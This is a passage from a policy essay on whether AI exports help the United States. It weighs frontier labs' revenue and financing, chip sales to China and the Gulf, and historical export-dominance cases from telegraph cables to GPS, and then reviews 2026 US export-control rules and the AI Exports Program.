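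A government that wants revenue for its AI laboratories should therefore help them sell to banks and software companies in Tokyo, Frankfurt and London. If it wants users, it should make AI cheap in Lagos and Jakarta. Mass use may bring in more revenue later, since OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and poor countries can grow richer, but neither advertising nor that growth will pay for data centers in 2027.

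### Sales, loans and shares

Anthropic is the best evidence for Wright's argument, because its customers have so far paid for most of what it does. In the first nine months of 2026 it earned $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, which covers more than answering customers' requests. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its share sale and still held $131 billion of it.

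But Anthropic mostly rents its computers. Amazon, Google and other suppliers pay for the buildings and chips up front, so the $650 billion that the four companies plan to spend matters more than any laboratory's accounts. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together would take in $108 billion a year worldwide. If a third of that came from abroad, it would be $36 billion, or between 5 and 6 percent of the four companies' planned spending.

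Lenders supply far more. The Bank of England estimated in November that the large cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion and expects AI businesses to need still more finance in 2027. The bonds equal nearly half of the $650 billion, although the Bank may count a slightly different group of companies and some of the money may be for later years.

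Much of the rest comes from the profits of older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software. These businesses earn a great deal abroad, so in one sense foreigners already help pay for the American frontier. A German shop that advertises on Google helps fund the next Gemini model even if nobody there has ever used AI. This supports Wright's general point about global sales, but it gives Washington no reason to prefer a high American share of the world's tokens.

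Shareholders have become another large source of funding. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion in its November share sale and $26 billion more in a private sale at the same price, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). The $117.6 billion total is more than ten times what foreign customers probably paid Anthropic in nine months.

Foreign revenue may matter most in helping Anthropic raise money, however, because investors wouldn't have paid so much for a company without customers. Sacra estimated that Anthropic's sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October, so the company raised about $1.50 for each dollar of yearly sales. If investors valued all sales equally and a third were foreign, about $39 billion of the money raised depended on business abroad. That figure is probably too high, because investors were also paying for what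 they expect Anthropic to build. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. To the extent that investors are backing that plan, frontier development attracts capital before it attracts customers.

Investors can also change their minds faster than customers can. OpenAI ended November with sales of about $50 billion a year, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week that month, though prices partly recovered. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

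SiliconANGLE's *The token economy* (2026) reports two circular arrangements. In one, a chipmaker invests in a cloud company, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. In the other, a laboratory promises to rent the cloud company's computers, then raises money from investors on the strength of that promise. Each company can truthfully record revenue while little new money enters the system. A bank's payment is new money whether the bank is in Tokyo or Ohio. If investors grew cautious, such payments would be worth much more to the laboratories than their present share of the financing suggests.

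Anthropic would need them soon. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. With the proceeds of the share sale, it can pay the first bills even if growth stops, but it can't pay the rest without many more customers or much more capital.

### Whether a chip sold to China adds income

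Wright was writing about chips, and recent evidence from that industry counts against him. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had lost the Chinese market, yet its revenue doubled in the year to October. Huang has since stepped down as chief executive, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief, is filling in. Wraight's *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (2026) reports that her $130 billion forecast for the next quarter excludes China.

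Nvidia grew without China because other buyers wanted every chip it could make. Suppose it can make 100 chips in a quarter, and buyers outside China want 130 at $40,000 each. Nvidia can sell them all 100 for $4 million. If it sends ten of those chips to China at the same price, its revenue stays the same, and the other buyers are 40 chips short instead of 30. If the Chinese customers pay $50,000 each, Nvidia's revenue rises by $100,000, or 2.5 percent. The buyer who goes without may be an American laboratory that would have used the chips for research.

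An extra bidder can also push up the price for everyone. Nvidia would then earn more on all 100 chips, but American cloud companies and laboratories, including those that build frontier models, would pay most of the increase.

The shortage looks real. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain, and its demand figures rely partly on reports from Google and a few heavy users. Anthropic's results also suggest a shortage, since it wouldn't have paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term computing if cheaper capacity had been available.

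More income is also unlikely to change Nvidia's research. In the quarter, the company spent $9.2 billion on all operating expenses, including research, and gave three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia can already finance any research project it thinks worthwhile, so any extra revenue from China would most likely go to shareholders.

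Nvidia can also use its income to secure future production. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, which should eventually mean more chips for all buyers. Chinese orders might persuade it to commit to more. But new production takes time, and until it arrives, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

But if demand fell short after Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion worth of supplies, sales to China would add to its income, because Chinese customers would take chips that nobody else wanted. Selling them older chips already in a warehouse would add income today for the same reason. Sales of older designs would not add income if Nvidia had to make them with production lines or memory that its newest chips need.

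Sriram Krishnan's version of the argument, that sales to China take revenue from Huawei, has a similar difficulty. Chan told Congress that Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's market in 2025 and that Huawei sold about half of them. He said China's main near-term bottleneck was factory capacity for advanced chips. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. Krishnan's argument becomes stronger once Huawei can make more chips than it can sell.

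### How Chinese laboratories pay for their models

Chinese laboratories have won users all over the world but earned little from them, so if Wright's theory is right, they should be falling far behind. They are behind, partly because they lack money. Chan listed limited capital and computing power among the constraints on China's AI startups. But the best Chinese model was about five months behind the frontier when it appeared in July, a smaller gap than one would expect for laboratories with a tenth of the revenue.

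Funding from parent companies and the state explains part of this. Alibaba can fund Qwen from its shopping and cloud businesses, though it plans to invest only about $18 billion a year in AI, less than 3 percent of what the four American companies planned for 2026. Wright estimates that Chinese cloud providers together have committed roughly $84 billion through 2027. The Chinese state also has a new $138 billion venture capital fund, with robotics among its main targets.

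The startups depend more on investors, and Z.ai is already publicly traded. For these companies, as for Anthropic, popularity abroad may help more by impressing investors than by bringing in revenue. Z.ai's shares jumped during the suspension of Claude Fable 5, though a higher share price gives a company cash only when it sells more shares.

Alibaba has another reason to accept little income from Qwen, which is that developers who start with a free model may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it. But they can just as easily rent Amazon's, and outside China they are more likely to. Moonshot is demanding a share of the big hosts' revenue to try to earn money when its models run on their servers.

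More foreign income would help Moonshot less than it would have helped a laboratory with spare chips, because by July Moonshot already had more demand than it could serve. It could still use the money to ease some of the shortage, for instance by outbidding other tenants for European data centers. But a higher offer doesn't help where American rules stop a landlord from renting to a Chinese company.

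Free Chinese models can reduce American companies' revenue even if they earn Chinese companies nothing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and suspects that cheaper competitors were one reason. OpenAI was also cutting prices aggressively, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to Chinese laboratories. If Chinese competition forced OpenAI and Anthropic to charge 10 percent less for the same amount of work, they would together lose about $2.7 billion a quarter, as much as the six leading Chinese companies combined seem to earn from AI.

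## What past dominance in technology exports brought

Foreign customers pay for only a small part of frontier AI, and the US government has cut them off from a hosted model only once, for less than three weeks. Older technologies have much longer records. Since the eighteenth century, several countries have led the world in exporting an important technology or have tried to keep one at home, and a few of them gained more than money from it. How much they gained depended on their market share, whether foreigners could find another supplier, and whether the government controlled the companies.

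### Britain's telegraph cables

Until 1907, undersea telegraph cables were the only quick way to send a message across an ocean. British companies owned two-thirds of the world's cables in 1892 and 24 of its 30 cable-laying ships in 1896, according to Bruton's *All-Red Line* (2015). The historian Daniel Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable* puts the British share of cables at 56.2 percent in 1908, when American firms had 19.5 percent. Ahvenainen's *The Far Eastern Telegraphs* (1981) puts the British share at about 80 percent up to the First World War. Some of the difference may come from how each source defines British ownership, since British investors also controlled cable companies registered elsewhere.

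Headrick thinks the 1908 figure overstates Britain's commercial position and understates its political one. Two American firms owned the busiest cables, which crossed the North Atlantic. But many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies, where officials could read the traffic. The dominant British group, Eastern and Associated, also controlled the American company that ran the transpacific cable.

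Private companies owned most of the cable network, on terms that favored the state. Chest of Books' *The Neutral Use Of Cables* quotes conditions that gave government messages priority, barred foreigners from working at the stations, and let the government occupy stations on British territory in wartime. Britain first used its position to censor foreign telegrams during the Boer War of 1899–1902. France and Germany then tried to build their own networks. Headrick calls the attempt hopeless, because cables cost too much and British ships could cut them in a war.

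On the first night of the war in 1914, the British ship Alert cut Germany's five Atlantic cables in the English Channel, and six more cables between Germany and Britain were gone within weeks, as Fairclough (2020) recounts in *The Ethical Challenge of Information Warfare*. Planners had devised the scheme in 1911 to force German messages onto wireless and other less secure routes, according to the US Navy historian Cox (2016) in *Zimmerman Telegram*. Britain also asked neutral countries to stop carrying German traffic. The United States and Liberia agreed, but Spain, Portugal and Brazil refused, so the British cut German cables in their territory too.

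Losing its cables made it harder for Germany to command forces overseas, raise money and buy supplies. It also forced German diplomats to use other countries' lines. In January 1917, the foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance and the return of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States entered the war. He sent the offer through American diplomatic channels, and it passed through Britain, where codebreakers read it.

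The American public learned of the telegram in March, and the United States declared war in April. Fairclough considers German attacks on American merchant ships the main reason, with the telegram adding to the pressure on President Wilson. Britain's codebreakers and its cables both contributed to this outcome. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, attributes Britain's wartime lead in signals intelligence largely to its place at the center of the cable network and its ownership of so many lines.

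Britain's own communications were almost impossible to cut. Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One* reports a 1911 calculation that an enemy would need to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. When Germans raided the cable station on the Cocos Islands in November 1914, they cut a decoy cable that the staff had laid.

Radio ended Britain's dominance after rival cables had failed to. By 1923, the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of high-powered long-distance stations and France had 3,150, while the whole British Empire had 700. France had invested heavily in radio because it had few cables and wanted to bypass the British ones. The British government hesitated because it was short of money and already had good connections to its empire.

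In 1924, Guglielmo Marconi showed that shortwave radio could reach Australia from England. A shortwave transmitter cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave station with the same reach and used a fiftieth of the electricity. Within six months of opening, the British Post Office's shortwave service took 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia. Eastern and Associated announced it would shut down. The government instead merged Britain's overseas cable and radio businesses so that radio revenue could pay for the cables.

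Keeping the old cables cost an estimated $2.5 million a year, but they were more secure than radio, which anyone with a receiver could listen to. In the Second World War, Britain's cable messages stayed secret, while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio traffic. By then Britain had lost most of its power over other countries' messages, but it could still protect its own.

### Russia's reactors

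A country that buys a reactor from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, usually needs Russian fuel, parts and engineers for decades. Howells, an energy researcher, links one in four of the world's reactors to Russia, including those in Russia itself. Russia has about 6 percent of the world's uranium production, 20 percent of the capacity to convert uranium into a gas, 46 percent of enrichment capacity and 10 percent of fuel fabrication. Few companies besides Rosatom can enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion that can sustain a chain reaction.

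Bellona's *European nuclear regulators warn of escalating accident risks in Ukraine this winter* (2026) puts Rosatom's foreign orders at $200 billion, though its export revenue has recently dipped.

The Kremlin doesn't need a special law to direct Rosatom, because the state owns it. How firmly a sale ties the customer depends on the contract, the financing and who owns the plant, according to OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026). Rosatom is building a plant at Akkuyu in Turkey that it will own and operate. Hungary will own its new reactors at Paks, but agreed to pay for them largely with a Russian loan.

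The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested these ties. Nuclear exports earn modest sums compared with oil and gas, DW points out, so their main value to Moscow is political. The European Union sanctioned Russian coal and then oil, but it largely left the nuclear trade alone in the first years of the war. Hungary opposed nuclear sanctions. Construction continued at Paks and at Akkuyu, although Turkey belongs to NATO, and Rosatom kept its projects in Egypt and Bangladesh.

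Finland, on the other hand, cancelled its Hanhikivi plant soon after the invasion, which was fairly easy because Rosatom hadn't built the reactor yet. CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Russia's Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* describes the war's effect on Russia's nuclear influence as mixed. Dependence seems to have protected a Russian business from sanctions, but there is less evidence that it led any government to support the war.

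Siddi and Silvan distinguish dependence on raw uranium, which customers can buy in many places, from dependence on enriched uranium and reactor services, which is harder to escape. Ukraine has escaped even the harder kinds. All its power reactors are of Soviet design, but it has replaced Russian fuel with fuel from the American company Westinghouse, which it first tested in 2005. Ukraine had an urgent reason to switch, though the change took most of two decades.

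### Japan's memory chips

In 1975, American companies that made chips for sale supplied the entire US market for DRAM, the main memory chip in computers. By 1986 their share had fallen to 5 percent, according to the Cato Institute's *Semiconductor Industry Foreign Competition*. Japanese companies had taken most of the rest. They also supplied the world's video recorders and many of its televisions, and these exports helped make Japan rich.

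Japan's chip exports didn't give its government much power over its customers. In a 1986 agreement with Washington, Japan promised to stop selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices and to help foreign companies win 20 percent of its home market within five years. The economist Douglas Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, ranks the agreement among the most controversial American trade policies of the decade. In April 1987 the Reagan administration accused Japan of breaking it and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

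Japan could have made threats of its own. In 1989 the politician Shintaro Ishihara wrote that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. The government didn't make this threat. Japan relied on American forces for its defense and on American shoppers for a large part of its export income, so a trade war would have hurt it badly. The chipmakers were also private companies competing for the same American customers.

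The agreement was a defeat for Japan, but it also helped Japanese firms. Baldwin (1994) points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory producers, about 90 percent of which were Japanese. The floor didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign rivals. American computer makers complained about the steep price rises, according to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*.

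Japan's companies kept much of the money, while their government gave up some control over its own market. South Korean companies took the lead in memory chips during the 1990s, after Japan had dominated for little more than a decade.

### Two attempts to restrict exports

Britain was the first country to mechanize cotton spinning, and Parliament tried to keep the machines from leaving. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists a series of laws restricting the export of textile machinery and tools, including acts of 1774 and 1781. Other laws forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in the 1820s and the ban on exporting machines in 1843. According to Jeremy, the policy had become steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce.

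Workers took their knowledge abroad. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, and his sons began building spinning equipment in Belgium in 1799, and in 1817 his son John founded a large works at Liège, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. In June 1825 a speaker told the House of Commons that smugglers were already exporting machinery of all kinds "very extensively", according to Hansard, the record of debates. Smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could even insure them, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*.

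The blog post also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this. Britain's customs service was too weak to catch many smugglers, whereas many foreign companies today take great care to obey American export rules for fear of the penalties.

In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage objected that Britain's ban on exporting machines sacrificed the people who made them to the manufacturers who used them. In the current argument over chip exports, Nvidia is in a similar position to the machine makers, and the American AI laboratories to the manufacturers. The cotton manufacturers' fears of foreign competition were exaggerated, or at least premature. Britain remained the leading exporter of cotton cloth for decades after the ban ended in 1843, even though foreigners could buy its best machines. The ban may have delayed some rivals, but nobody can say by how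 much, and Britain evidently didn't need it to stay ahead.

American communications satellites are a more recent case. In 1998, amid fears that satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress passed a law that reclassified satellites and their parts as weapons. The State Department took over export licensing in 1999 under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* states that the law limited American manufacturers' sales abroad and encouraged foreign rivals.

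American manufacturers then lost substantial market share, though estimates of the loss vary. The Space Review gives an average share of 83 percent before the change and 50 percent after it. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR Free* starts from a lower share, 63 percent in 1996–98. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported a fall of 30 percentage points in 2000 alone, to 45 percent, which implies a share of 75 percent in 1999, when the stricter rules were already in force.

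Such large swings are possible because customers order few satellites each year. In a hypothetical year with 25 orders, each order is 4 percent of the market, so a company that loses seven or eight orders loses about 30 points of market share.

The best evidence against the rules concerns particular customers. The Space Review found that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the American rules since 1999. Chinese operators bought from Europe and elsewhere instead. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that some European manufacturers advertised their satellites as free of American controls.

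But the industry had other troubles. Worldwide revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to less than $10 billion in 1999, according to the trade magazine Via Satellite (2000). The magazine said it might be impossible to tell how much of the lost share was due to the controls. In a 2008 article, Via Satellite also blamed companies for moving work abroad. The controls very probably lost American companies the Chinese market and some sales elsewhere, but the evidence doesn't support blaming the controls for the whole decline.

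In return for those losses, Washington kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but it didn't prevent China from buying good satellites. Congress agreed to loosen the rules at the end of 2012, but customers had found other suppliers by then. William Reinsch, a former official in charge of export policy, had already called the loss of market share permanent in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

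### A free signal and its rivals

The United States took the opposite approach with the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of military satellites whose signals receivers use to calculate their position. Anyone can use the civilian signal for free, and phone makers, airlines and farmers around the world came to rely on it. The American government kept full control, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one.

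Free access made GPS the world's standard. It also helped American companies that sold receivers, but the United States isn't known to have won a major concession from another government by threatening to withhold the signal. Europe and China built their own systems in case it tried. The European Union spent more than €10 billion on Galileo, which began offering services in 2016, and China completed BeiDou in 2020. Russia maintained GLONASS, which the Soviet Union had started during the Cold War.

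An ordinary phone now receives signals from several satellite navigation systems at once. The United States therefore lost most of whatever power it had over GPS users, but the number of users doesn't reflect this loss because nearly all of them still use GPS.

### A monopoly without exports

The United States exported no atomic bombs, so its nuclear monopoly is a test case for leading at the frontier without exporting. The monopoly lasted from the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Soviet test surprised even people who had predicted its timing fairly well.

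In those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its grip on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin. Some historians have argued that President Truman used the bomb on Japan partly to influence Moscow. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* considers that argument overstated and discusses the period under the heading of a "futile strategy".

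The monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had few bombs, about a dozen in 1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, and the new Strategic Air Command was still working out how to use them. The threat was also useful only in a very large dispute, because Soviet leaders did not have to believe that Truman would destroy one of their cities over an election in Poland.

The nuclear monopoly may have succeeded in that kind of dispute. Warren and Siracusa (2021), in *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly*, write that all Western plans against a possible Soviet attack relied on it. The Soviet army didn't invade Western Europe or shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin during the blockade. Stalin might have held back anyway, but if the bomb deterred him, the monopoly prevented a war, which is worth far more than a trade concession.

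### How the cases compare

| Case | Largest share | Could customers replace it? | Government control | Gain besides sales | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cables | 56 to 80% before 1914 | Not before radio | Strong in wartime | Interception; isolation of Germany | About 60 years |
| Russian reactors | 40 to 46% of enrichment | Slowly | Full | Some protection from sanctions | Continues |
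| Japanese memory | About 90% of producers | Within several years | Weak | None; Japan made concessions | 10 to 15 years |
| British textile machines | No reliable figure | Yes, by hiring British workers | Legal ban, poorly enforced | Perhaps some delay to rivals | Ban repealed in 1843 |
| American satellites | 63 to 83% before 1999 | Yes, from Europe | Strict licensing | No launches on Chinese rockets | Share fell by 2000 |
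| GPS | Nearly all civilian users | Not until rivals had satellites | Full | Few known concessions | Still widely used; rivals since the 2010s |
| Atomic bomb | 100% | Not before August 1949 | Full | Perhaps deterrence | 4 years |

A large market share didn't bring power by itself. Japan's share of memory chips was larger than most estimates of Britain's share of cables, yet Japan made concessions. Britain and Russia did better because their customers couldn't switch suppliers quickly and their governments could direct the companies. Farrell and Newman found similar conditions behind the use of SWIFT against Iran.

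Japan's experience complicates the adoption-first view because it shows that a seller also depends on its customers, and a rich customer can threaten to stop buying. The United States could make this threat to Japan because it was both Japan's largest market and its protector. A small country that buys American AI can't make that threat, but the European Union might be able to.

Britain benefited most from its telegraph cables in wartime. In peacetime, its censorship mainly gave France and Germany a reason to look for other routes. GPS gave Europe and China a similar reason to seek alternatives, because they knew the United States could cut off their access, even though it hadn't.

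The two attempts to restrict exports give some support to opponents of chip controls, but in both cases buyers had other suppliers. A Belgian manufacturer could hire Cockerill, and a Chinese satellite operator could buy from a European company. Chinese laboratories have far fewer alternatives for advanced chips, so similar controls might hold them back more. The satellite case is more relevant to hosted models, which customers can replace much more easily than chips.

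### Why the comparison is limited

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened. The American company Singer sold most of the world's sewing machines in the early twentieth century, but historians don't credit it with helping to win a war. A fair sample of dominant exporters would include many more companies like Singer, and the average political gain would probably be much smaller.

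The effects of exports are also hard to separate from the power that made them possible. Britain had the capital to lay cables and an empire that needed them. In wartime, the Royal Navy could protect British cables and cut German ones. Denmark's Great Northern company ran the telegraph line across Russia to China, but that didn't make Denmark a great power. With a weaker navy, Britain might have got little more from its cables than Denmark did. The American lead in AI chips raises the same problem, because the United States was already the strongest country when Nvidia began selling them.

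AI also differs from cables and reactors. Anyone sending a telegram to America had to rely on whoever owned the cable. Users of a hosted model rely on its provider in a similar way, but a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own computers. A reactor can run for 60 years, while a data center's chips may be out of date in five. A data center's owner can therefore change suppliers much sooner than a reactor's owner, although a supplier with no good rivals gets a new chance to set terms each time the chips are replaced.

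AI is also getting cheaper much faster than radio did. Shortwave ruined the cable business by making a transmitter of a given reach 20 times cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold each year, so a 20-fold drop takes about 14 months. The leading country gets these savings too, but they may not preserve its power over customers. Marconi's company was British, and so was the Post Office service that took most of the traffic to India away from the cables.

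## What each view implies for policy

Parliament had to decide only whether spinning machines could leave Britain, but a government with an AI industry has to make separate decisions about selling chips, renting them out, selling a model's answers and giving the model away. The table shows what the three views recommend on five decisions that Washington faced in 2026. Few strategists have taken a position on all five, so some entries are inferences from a view's reasoning.

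| Decision | Adoption-first | Frontier-first | Domestic diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to China | Sell older designs and take revenue from Huawei | Refuse | Low priority; strict controls push China to make its own |
| Selling chips to the Gulf and other third countries | Sell quickly, along with American models | Sell only to secure sites, after American laboratories have enough | Sell what American users can spare |
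| Letting Chinese firms rent chips abroad | Allow ordinary business use | Stop any use for training | Low priority |
| American AI Exports Program | Expand it in markets where China competes | Accept it if it takes no chips from laboratories | Put training and adoption at home first |
| Chinese models in the United States | Divided: Nvidia profits from them, model companies lose | Stop distillation; a ban on use matters less | Allow them where they are safe, because they are cheap |

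### Chips for China

In January 2026, the Commerce Department loosened its restrictions on exporting certain advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that license applications would be denied with a case-by-case review, which made sales of Nvidia's H200 possible.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the exports must not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. A seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If it ships 400,000 to American customers, it can ship at most 200,000 to China and Macau, a third of the combined total. Buyers also have to screen the people who use the chips remotely.

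If officials can enforce them, these conditions address the complaint that selling chips to China leaves American laboratories short of them. They don't address the objection in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, which is that the chips help Chinese laboratories train better models.

Beijing then discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, although the chip outperformed the Chinese ones available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China isn't sprinting toward AGI, since a country doing so wouldn't turn down the better chip. But Chinese laboratories could still rent newer Nvidia chips abroad at the time, so refusing the H200 may not have set them back much. The policy brought Nvidia much less Chinese business than Sacks and Krishnan had hoped.

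American policy keeps changing direction, according to an article in Lawfare, because the companies that the country relies on for its technological lead now lose billions of dollars in sales to export controls. Officials therefore tighten the rules and then loosen them, which the article argues let China stockpile equipment legally. Such a policy can fail by the standards of both views, because it supplies China when the rules are loose and gives it a reason to build its own industry when they are strict.

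### Chips for the Gulf

Adoption-first thinking has had more effect in the Gulf. The Commerce Department has authorized large chip purchases by the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions, according to CSIS. In November 2026, the administration agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the federal government's new official term for AI.) At $40,000 per chip, a $20 billion deal would give Qatar 500,000 chips, ten times the basic national cap in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

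An official who puts frontier leadership first would ask who operates the sites and who could steal a model from them. The official might refuse even a secure site while American laboratories are paying extra for computing power at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Someone who puts domestic adoption first has no specific objection to Qatar, but American hospitals and factories need some of the same computing power.

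Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a compromise after the AI Diffusion Rule was rescinded. Washington would keep sorting countries into tiers, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland more generously, and use chips to make deals with countries that lean toward neither the United States nor China. Carnegie also warned that too much control would cut American companies off from major markets and probably slow AI development. The administration has since made deals one country at a time, which lets it ask each buyer for something different but leaves other countries unsure what terms they will get.

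### Chips that Chinese companies rent

On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that its chip license requirement covers companies based in China wherever they operate, according to Wise (2026) of the law firm Crowell & Moring. A Chinese company therefore needed a license to put Nvidia chips in its own data center in Malaysia, but it could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

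Congress had tried to close this gap. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 but the bill stalled in the Senate, and that a revised bill also passed the House but met resistance from industry and foreign governments. The administration adopted a rule without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, though Commerce issued it. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick attribute the rule largely to a scandal over Megaspeed, a company at the center of reports about Chinese access to Nvidia chips abroad.

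The rule took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out how it controls the chips instead of the rental. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license too.

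Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is far above what a company needs to run a small model and far below what a laboratory needs to train a frontier model. It applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one. A Chinese company could still spread its customers' requests over many unconnected sites, but a large training run is much harder to divide that way. Data centers already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

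The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The chips that run this software can also train language models, so the exemption works only if the data center's operator can tell which of the two a customer is using them for.

The rule mostly follows the frontier-first view because it will probably slow Chinese training, as Moonshot's own expectations suggest. Its effect on adoption is harder to predict. A Chinese laboratory that serves foreign customers from rented servers may lose those customers, but they could get the same open-weight model from Amazon. If they did, America's share of the cloud market would rise while its share of the models in use stayed the same.

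The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. Amazon can therefore supply its own data center in Jakarta more easily than Indosat can expand GPU Merdeka, the cloud service that runs Sahabat-AI.

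### The American AI Exports Program

The program began with groups of companies that offer every layer of the stack. By July 2026 companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups. Nineteen companies lead them, some leading several. American commercial diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The groups also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

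IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out that selection for the US AI export program brings government support but not an export contract. After 16 months, the program had mainly produced a list of sellers.

Even signed contracts would be weak evidence of success. Just Security's *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) proposes testing for additionality, meaning whether federal support changes what happens. If the program backs ten deals worth $1 billion each and nine would have gone ahead anyway, it can advertise $10 billion in exports but has added only $1 billion. The first project officials marketed under the program was a data center in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already buy American technology.

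The same article criticizes the call for proposals for naming no target countries and explaining its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words. It also argues that, even with clearer instructions, the deals that need government help would be the most likely to lack a sound business case, and the countries where China competes hardest would be the most likely to want suppliers from both sides.

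China already sells to those countries. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes "AI in a box" packages from Alibaba and Huawei that combine chips, cloud services and models for buyers with little technical experience. CSIS adds that Huawei has built relationships in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where its weaker chips can appeal to buyers as part of a cheap package from a company that knows the national network.

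Brazil and Indonesia, two of the most contested markets, are also on the new license list. Washington therefore made it harder for local companies there to buy American AI technology in the same week that it offered a range of it to foreign buyers. Faster reviews for the chosen groups may ease this, but they don't help a Brazilian company that wants chips without an American partner.

A second track, which opened for applications on November 30, lets companies apply for support on a particular deal and supply only the layers the customer wants. This fixes the requirement that Dean Ball, who helped write the original order, has called a mistake.

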